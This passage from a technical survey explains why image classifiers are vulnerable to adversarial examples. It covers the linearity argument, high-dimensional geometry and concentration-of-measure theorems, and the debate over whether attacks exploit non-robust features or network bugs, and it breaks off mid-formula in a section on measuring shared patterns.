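Any explanation of adversarial examples has to fit several experimental findings:

- Small, carefully chosen perturbations fool networks that random noise of the same size hardly affects.
- In an ordinary network, almost every image has an error close by.
- Perturbations transfer. Many that fool one network also fool another, which often gives the same wrong answer.
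- Adversarial training helps, but only partly.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. This was nearly the opposite of early speculation, which blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In one version of the earlier idea, errors are scattered through the input space in countless tiny pockets. That can't easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two separately trained networks would be very unlikely to have their pockets in the same places.

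### Many small changes that add up

The argument starts with the simplest classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights, the score of an altered image is

$$w \cdot (x+\delta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta .$$

As in FGSM, the attacker changes every value by the full ε, increasing it if its weight is positive and decreasing it if its weight is negative. This raises the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. With more values, the attacker can add up more small changes while the limit on each one stays the same.

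Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and an attacker can change each input value by ε = 8/255. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score moves by $8/255 \times 0.01 \times 3072$, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel out. The average movement is then zero, and the typical size is about $8/255 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or 0.017. Random changes would have to be about 55 times as large to have the same effect as the matched ones. That is 1.74 per value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

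Linear classifiers are easy to fool, so vulnerability doesn't require a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are nonlinear overall but are built from nearly linear parts. The common ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network built from such units is exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space. Designers choose such parts because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted an image of a digit by increasing amounts in the FGSM direction and found that the class scores changed along nearly straight lines. The wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, so the errors filled a broad region rather than a tiny pocket.

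Broad regions also help to explain transfer. A perturbation raises a network's loss if it points roughly along the gradient, and networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and gave the attacked digits to two simpler models, a linear model and an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored example. When the linear model and the deep network both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. The deep network's errors therefore look a lot like those of a linear model, although Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity doesn't explain all of them.

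The RBF network got 55.4% of digits wrong under FGSM, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Such networks generalise poorly, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions to fit the data well. They concluded that making models easy to train is in tension with making them resistant to attack.

For a linear model, the attack always reduces the lead of the correct class by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Adversarial training can help only by making this sum smaller relative to the lead. A deep network can instead represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels. The linear argument therefore explains why ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable, but it doesn't show that vulnerability is unavoidable.

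### Where the linear argument falls short

Taken literally, the linearity argument is false for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version do not lie in the same linear region, and that the network was more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linearity assumption behind the explanation. That goes a little too far, because the loss can still rise almost steadily across many regions if the slope changes little from one to the next.

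The success of PGD is a bigger problem for the linearity explanation. If a network were truly linear, an attacker would gain nothing by measuring the slopes again after each step, as PGD does. In practice this can help a lot, especially against networks trained only on FGSM images. Linearity describes ordinary networks better than it describes networks that have learned to resist a one-step attack.

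The argument also doesn't explain why the correct class leads by so little. In the example above, if each value of an image had magnitude 0.25 and the same sign as its weight, the image would contribute $0.25 \times 0.01 \times 3072$, or about 7.7, to the score, and a change of 0.96 could not cancel that. A linear classifier is fragile only if the classes differ little along its weights. Something about the data or the training must produce such weights. One possibility is boundary tilting, in which the boundary between classes is slanted in a way that brings it close to the data.

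### Networks with random weights

One way to separate the effect of a network's design from the effect of training is to study networks that have had no training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, did this for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. Their network gives one of two answers, depending on whether its output is positive or negative. The theorem makes these assumptions:

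- The program draws every weight independently from a bell curve whose spread depends on the layer's width, as in a standard way of starting training.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the input grows.
- The number of values stored at each position does not grow too much from one layer to the next. It is at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions, and at most equal to the number of positions.
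- The grid of positions is large and wraps around at the edges.
- The non-linear function in each unit is smooth, which excludes ReLU itself but includes smoothed versions of it.
- No input value is larger than 1 in size.

Under these assumptions, a single gradient step changes the answer for any given input with a probability of at least 95%. The length of the step depends on the number of layers and on the non-linear function, but not on the size of the input. The length of a typical input $x$ grows with the square root of the number of values $d$, so unless most of the values are close to zero, the perturbation is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 1.8%, and for an ImageNet image it is about 0.26%. To get the size of the perturbation relative to the image, these percentages have to be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

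The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output at the starting input is at most some constant $a$ in size. The gradient there has a length of at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$. Following the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

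which is more than $a$ and enough to change the sign. A slightly longer argument shows that one straight step also works. The last of the three facts means that the network is nearly linear close to the input, just as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed.

Perturbations of this order are essentially the smallest possible, since fooling even a random linear classifier takes perturbations this large. Researchers had already proved similar results for fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extended these results to convolutional networks without restricting their width, but the perturbations were larger and the proof did not show how to find them.

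The theorem applies to the random weights a network starts with, but not to the weights it has after training. Researchers have also proved that some trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples, but the networks in use are much deeper. Adversarial training can make a network of the same design considerably more robust by giving it different weights, so the design alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is. Random weights also don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random weights have almost unrelated gradients, so a perturbation made for one would rarely work on the other. Whatever trained networks have in common must therefore come from the data and the training.

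### Noise and the nearest error

Geometric explanations start from concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set that takes up half the space lies within a short distance of almost all the rest.

The standard example is the surface of a ball with a radius of 1. In three dimensions, the northern half together with a strip reaching 0.05 south of the equator covers 52.5% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, it covers at least 98.7%. A random point on that surface has 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.018 in size. Nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. An isoperimetric inequality extends this result to other shapes. Among all sets covering half the surface, a half sphere grows the least when extended by a fixed distance, so any other such set, together with a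 strip of the same width around it, also covers at least 98.7%.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used similar geometry to connect adversarial examples with ordinary mistakes on noisy images. Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise to an image, meaning an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ for every colour value, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, its distance from the clean image is exactly

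$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 from the clean image.

The noise is much longer, with a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. Only the component of the noise toward the boundary can cause an error. This component is a single random draw with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it exceeds 0.23, the distance to the boundary, about once in a hundred times. Nearly all of the noise's length lies in the other 3,071 directions, which run parallel to the boundary. An attacker puts the whole perturbation in the direction of the boundary and so needs less than a twentieth of the length.

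The same formula shows how hard it is to move the boundary away. For the boundary to be 0.5 from the image, the usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10, the classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one in about 3.5 million noisy copies of it at σ = 0.1, so even a 1% error rate is far too high.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error of a different class only 0.024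 away, so a prediction based on noise errors for one class can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues did not need to assume a flat boundary for the noisy copies themselves. By the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows, and the five networks they tested were already close to the bound. A network therefore has to make fewer errors under noise to move errors much further from noisy images.

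Adversarial training reduced noise errors on CIFAR-10, as it should if this account is right. Training on noisy images also made networks moderately more robust to attacks. But Ford and colleagues found an exception in the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resisted small perturbations better but did no better under noise. Its decision boundary was not approximately flat. The link between noise errors and adversarial distance is therefore strong for clean images but has exceptions. It also doesn't explain why networks make errors under noise at all.

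### Why random tests miss nearby errors

A failure under noise points to a nearby adversarial example, but success under noise hardly rules one out. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved this for an image at distance ε from a flat boundary. If a tester draws random perturbations from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the image, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

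$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about one in ten million when the ball's radius is ten times the size of the smallest attack. At five times, it is about $3 \times 10^{-28}$, so the tester would never see an error.

Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks. They trained separate networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations. Perturbations up to twice the length of the attack caused an error on only 0.17% of the images, compared with 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times. On two standard ImageNet networks, random perturbations up to ten times the length of the attack caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images on which the attack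 succeeded.

The results follow the pattern the theory predicts, but the error rate is much higher. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 perturbations of ten times the attack's length should cause an error on about one image in 5,000, but they caused one on about two in five. This may be because the boundary curves towards the image in other directions, or because the attack missed closer errors. The mismatch is modest in terms of distance, though. With a flat boundary, noise would have to be around 17 times as long as the attack to produce an error rate of about one in 2,000, and the real networks reached roughly that rate at ten times.

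Sutton and colleagues also built a simple model that reproduces most of the puzzling facts at once. Its two classes each fill a ball of radius 1, with the centres very close together, and the classifier is a flat boundary halfway between the centres. If the points are spread evenly, the dimension is 3,072 and the centres are 0.1 apart, the balls overlap almost completely, yet the classifier is right at least 98.9% of the time. Most points are still close to the boundary, the gradient points straight at it, and a perturbation that works on one point usually works on others of the same class. Random noise almost never changes the classification. The results also hold for unevenly spread points, provided the density stays below a fixed multiple of the uniform density. They also proved similar results for curved boundaries and other distributions, with guarantees that depend on how the data lie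 around the boundary.

Training on random noise is an inefficient defense because the noise seldom points in a harmful direction. In Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, even large noise during training hardly reduced the share of images on which an attack could fool the network, and it greatly reduced accuracy. Ford and colleagues were more positive about noise training because it increased the distance to the nearest error, though adversarial training increased that distance more.

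### Theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable

If almost every point in a high-dimensional space is close to any set of reasonable size, then almost every image might be close to an error, however well the network is trained. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved a result of this kind for an artificial task. The data are spread evenly over two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to say which sphere a point belongs to. Measuring the point's distance from the centre solves the task perfectly.

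According to the theorem, if a classifier is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, where $p$ is at least one half but less than 1, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. This holds for any classifier, but only if the data are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives an average distance of about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. Doubling the average distance to the nearest error would require reducing the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

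Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the 500-dimensional task, and in all of them the nearest errors were about as far away as this limit allowed for their error rates. In a separate experiment, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack restricted to the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. Its output depends on a weighted sum of the squares of the rotated coordinates, and it is perfect only if all 500 weights lie between $1/1.3^2$ (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, most of the weights were outside this range. For a random point, the errors in the weights average out, so the network is almost always right. An attacker instead moves the point towards the coordinates with wrong weights. With unlimited fresh training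 data, the same network learned a perfect solution that had no adversarial examples.

The theorem therefore implies that errors must be close if there are any, but not that there must be errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for the two spheres, using a different method. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes a result with a similar condition for uniformly random strings of $n$ bits. For any classifier with an error rate of 1%, an attacker can raise that rate to 50% by flipping on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits.

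Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the condition that the classifier makes errors. They treated images as points in a cube where each of $n$ values lies between 0 and 1, and made these assumptions:

- The images of class $c$ have a density that never exceeds some finite number $U_c$, where a density of 1 everywhere means perfectly even spreading.
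- The classifier gives a label to every point in the cube, including meaningless noise.
- The region that the classifier labels $c$ takes up at most half the cube.

A random image of class $c$ is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The formula has $\pi$ in the exponent where the published theorem has $2\pi$, an error that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected using the proof. For evenly spread images and ε = 1, the guarantee is 99.3%, even though the cube's diagonal is 55.4 for CIFAR-10-sized images.

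Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound for data on a sphere, under the same kind of assumptions. In another version, the attacker may change only a limited number of values, but by any amount. For evenly spread CIFAR-sized images, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough for a guarantee of 99%.

The guarantee is weak for the L-infinity norm. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for evenly spread images, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter version can help when a class occupies a very small part of the cube. Otherwise there seems to be little room for improvement, because Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets grow almost as slowly under this norm as the formula allows.

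The theorem also counts any point that the classifier labels differently from the original as an adversarial example, even if the correct label has also changed. A perfect classifier can therefore have adversarial examples in this sense wherever two classes meet.

### Natural images are not spread like that

Photographs fill almost none of the cube, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, while a random point in the cube looks like television static. The density of a real class can therefore be very high, and the guarantee weakens as $U_c$ grows. At ε = 1, it disappears once $U_c$ reaches 146.

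Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how small the occupied part is, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. For each class, they computed the volume of a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They needed more images than colour values, so they first made at least 30,000 altered copies per class, for example by flipping, rotating and cropping, which makes the estimates rough.

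They expressed the volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. At 32 by 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80 for the seeds, so the box takes up $e^{-0.80 \times 3072}$ of the cube, or about one part in $10^{1067}$, and $U_c$ is at least the inverse of that. The formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two images of pure noise. The problem grows with resolution because λ for the seeds rose to 2.91 at 96 by 96 pixels.

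The theorem for the two spheres has a similar problem. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a set containing 1% of MNIST digits that was as far as possible from the others, and found one at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of MNIST allows errors to be much further away than they are. Unlike points spread evenly over a sphere, the digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, which leaves room to put errors far from the rest. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

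Dimension alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a classifier is either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the L2 distance at which the best possible classifier fails. The image's L2 norm also doubles, so robustness becomes neither harder nor easier to achieve. Ordinary networks did become more fragile on the larger digits, but after adversarial training the distances at which networks failed grew roughly as the theorem predicts. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, yet networks were much more vulnerable on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which are less tightly concentrated than digits.

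### Attacks still get easier as images grow

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that larger natural images are easier to attack. The theorems do not guarantee this, because their assumptions do not hold for natural images. To keep the content the same across sizes, the researchers shrank each high-resolution picture to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, covering four designs with and without three kinds of defence, including adversarial training. For each network, they measured the perturbation needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

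The study reports perturbations as the mean squared change per colour value. For the most robust network at each size, this fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for the generated pictures. Converting the figures gives the typical change per value and the total L2 distance:

| Pictures | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 distance, 64 × 64 | L2 distance, 400 × 400 |
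|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The total distance went up, so "easier" here means that each value has to change less. If the larger pictures had been enlarged copies, the L2 distance should have grown by a factor of 6.25, as in the MNIST theorem, but it grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.7. The perturbation therefore became much smaller relative to the picture, and this relative size matters most for whether people notice it.

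For targeted attacks, the extra perturbation needed to reach a particular wrong class also shrank as the images got larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that this extra perturbation becomes negligible in high dimensions if every class keeps a fixed share of the cube and the density of each class stays bounded. However, their own measurements contradict the assumption of bounded density.

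The experiments therefore support the prediction but not the proof. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from how high-dimensional geometry interacts with real data or from the design of the networks. The trend was strongest for the generated pictures, where the network must identify which AI system made each one. The researchers suggest that high resolution may do more harm when a network has to rely on weak cues.

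## The explanation from predictive patterns that people do not use

Linearity and geometry do not explain why training produces weights along which the classes differ so little, or why separately trained networks make the same mistakes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace both to the data. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, even on images the network has never seen. People don't use these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy does, and an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation.

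### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It might measure how furry the picture looks, or how strong some fine texture is. The definitions assume two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and rescale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

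$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays correlated with the label under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. For example, if a feature has a correlation of 0.8 and an attacker can shift it by 0.1, the correlation only falls to 0.7, so the feature is robust. A feature with a correlation of 0.3 is non-robust if the attacker can shift it by 0.5, because the correlation then falls to −0.2.

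Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of pattern. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed this for two classes whose images are normally distributed around opposite averages. If the values in an image vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each value by its average divided by its variance. Suppose an image has only two values. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each average is two standard deviations from zero, so the two values predict the class equally well, but the classifier gives the first a weight of $1/0.25 = 4$ and the second a weight of $0.1/0.0025 = 40$.

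Using both values gives an error rate of about 0.2%, compared with 2.3% for the first value alone, but it makes the classifier more fragile. Shifting the second value by 0.2 cancels the whole score of an average image, whereas a classifier that used only the first value would withstand any shift of less than 1. Because the classes differ very slightly but reliably in the second value, training for accuracy can produce the fragile weights that the linear argument left unexplained. Adversarial training in this model acts as if the data varied more than they do, which reduces the second weight much more than the first. It also reduces accuracy somewhat, a trade-off that theorists have proved for certain kinds of data.

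### Rebuilding the training set from robust features

To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and then train a network in the ordinary way:

1. They adversarially trained a network and recorded $g(x)$, the activity of its last layer before the class scores, for every training image $x$.
2. For each $x$, they took an unrelated training image and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its activity matched $g(x)$.
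3. They gave the result the label of $x$ and trained a new network on these rebuilt images, without any attacks.

The unrelated starting image has nothing to do with the label, so only features that the robust network uses should still predict it. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the activity of an ordinary network. They tested all the networks on the normal test set:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
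|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained without adversarial examples became partly robust because its training images were different. The network's design and training procedure therefore can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability.

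The robustness is much weaker under other attacks, though. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained on such rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 12.37% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network at 8/255.

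To find the reason, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the images again, this time from the network trained on the first rebuilt set. The results looked like those from an ordinary network, which suggests that non-robust features had come back. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes an explanation in which many small, predictive patterns that look meaningless by themselves are entangled with the larger patterns that people recognise. If so, nobody can filter one kind out of a dataset and leave the other. An ordinary network can extract fragile patterns from images built to contain only robust ones.

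### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment is the more surprising one. It tests whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to classify normal photographs:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and used PGD to perturb the image, within an L2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so that the network saw the target class.
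3. They replaced the correct label with the target class.
4. They trained a new network on these images only, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked the target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the CIFAR-10 list, so every cat was relabeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They also ran the experiment on a subset of ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

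| Training images and labels | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, the training set with next-class labels looks mislabelled. Someone who trusted it would learn to call cats "deer" and get every cat in the test set wrong. The network instead gave the correct label to 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the next-class label to only 16.2%. Guessing would give the correct label to 10%.

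Only the perturbation connects the picture of a cat with the label "deer". For the new network to recognise real deer, the perturbation must contain something that real photographs of deer also contain. If it had reflected only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks and gained nothing on normal photographs. The result is hard to explain if the vulnerability comes entirely from overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training images that don't occur in new ones.

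Perturbations made against an adversarially trained network had a very different effect. A network trained on those images with next-class labels gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the next-class label 65.5% of the time, because it had learned from the visible objects, such as cats, as a person would.

This also explains transfer. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them for one network will reverse them for others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the perturbed images with next-class labels. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's perturbations when trained normally. The theory predicts this correlation, but with only five designs the evidence is suggestive at best.

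### The argument and its weak points

The full argument has four premises:

- Images contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.
- Ordinary training makes networks rely on these patterns.
- Standard attacks work by reversing them.
- Separately trained networks learn many of the same patterns, so perturbations transfer.

If all four are true, removing flaws from networks won't be enough to make them robust. Training also has to discourage networks from using information that would help them on normal images.

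The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper in 2019, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset has features that satisfy it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed how to construct such a feature by adding a useless but easily shifted component to a robust feature. The sum is useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from the robust part.

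Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definitions allow this, but replied that the next-class experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. An attack on such a feature would change only its useless component. Its robust part would still indicate "cat" in an image labelled "deer", so the new network trained on those images would fail on normal ones.

#### Did visible features leak into the perturbations?

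A small perturbation can also slightly shift a robust feature. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages zero for that label. After the attack, the values are 1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs, which average 0.1. The feature now predicts the label slightly, and a network could learn from it. If every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat "dog", the attack can't make the feature match the label, because the images labelled "cat" then have a value of −0.9, which still strongly indicates a dog.

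Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images, so leakage explains part of that result. Goh compares this with 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report about 88% for the ImageNet subset and 63.3% for CIFAR-10. The share due to leakage is therefore larger than Goh's comparison suggests, and more complex robust features might leak more. With next-class labels, the classifier reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that result. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the next-class version partly to exclude leakage.

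The same problem affects a recent test on medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Networks trained on the perturbed images reached a balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) of 59.24% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, compared with 50%. The researchers attribute this to non-robust features alone, but their design doesn't support such a strong conclusion because they didn't run the next-class version.

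The researchers' other comparison avoids this problem. On the tissue slides, an ordinary network reached 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. When the researchers blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, the adversarially trained network did better, with 45.78% against 24.89%. They found the same reversal on most of the other collections. The fragile patterns seem to help when new images come from the same source, but to fail under ordinary changes as well as under attack.

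#### Does the new network just copy the old one?

Eric Wallace suggested another explanation in the *Distill* discussion. The new labels always match the first network's answers, so the new network may be copying that network's behaviour, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be copying the old one's weights. They argued that if it copies the old one's features instead, that is what their own hypothesis describes, because features that were useless on normal photographs would still be useless after copying.

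The best evidence against simple copying comes from Nakkiran's experiment, which was meant as a criticism of the paper.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network and no others. Besides the target network $f$, the attack uses ten further networks $f_i$ trained on the same task from different random starting weights. It looks for a small perturbation that minimises

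$$L(f, x+\delta, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x+\delta, y)\big].$$

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct one. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these images, under an L-infinity limit of 8/255:

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
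| The same image fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the images gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the images gives the next-class label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The images from the new attack matched the target network's answers just as well as the PGD images did, but a network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal photographs. Agreement with the target network is therefore not enough to explain the original result. The experiment also shows that a network can make errors on slightly changed versions of nearly every image for reasons unrelated to predictive patterns in the data. Nakkiran calls these errors bugs.

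Adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran made a dataset of images that were all black (−1) or all white (+1), with noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can tell black from white even if every pixel is changed by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised the wrong labels. Perturbations of 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network could memorise the wrong labels, it was robust.

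Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing bugs won't remove the problem. They also saw support for their account of transfer, since the examples that failed to transfer were the ones from which models learned nothing.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is less convincing when it cites its CIFAR-10 result, 43.7% correct labels against 16.2% next-class labels, as evidence that networks prefer the non-robust features. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with PGD, the network gave the next-class label more often than the correct one. With an L2 limit of 2.5, the correct label was again more common, but only narrowly, at 33.2% against 27.3%. The kind of feature a network prefers evidently depends on the attack and the training.

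Nakkiran also pointed out that an attacker who can perturb every training image could sabotage the network while leaving all the labels correct. By the symmetry of the next-class experiment, perturbations of L2 size 0.5 should make a CIFAR-10 network call cats "birds" and dogs "deer" 43.7% of the time.

### How many attacks use shared patterns

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, then, and what matters is how common each is. Crawford and colleagues estimate this by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaging their answers. For each successful attack, they compute

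$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean images of the two classes}},$$

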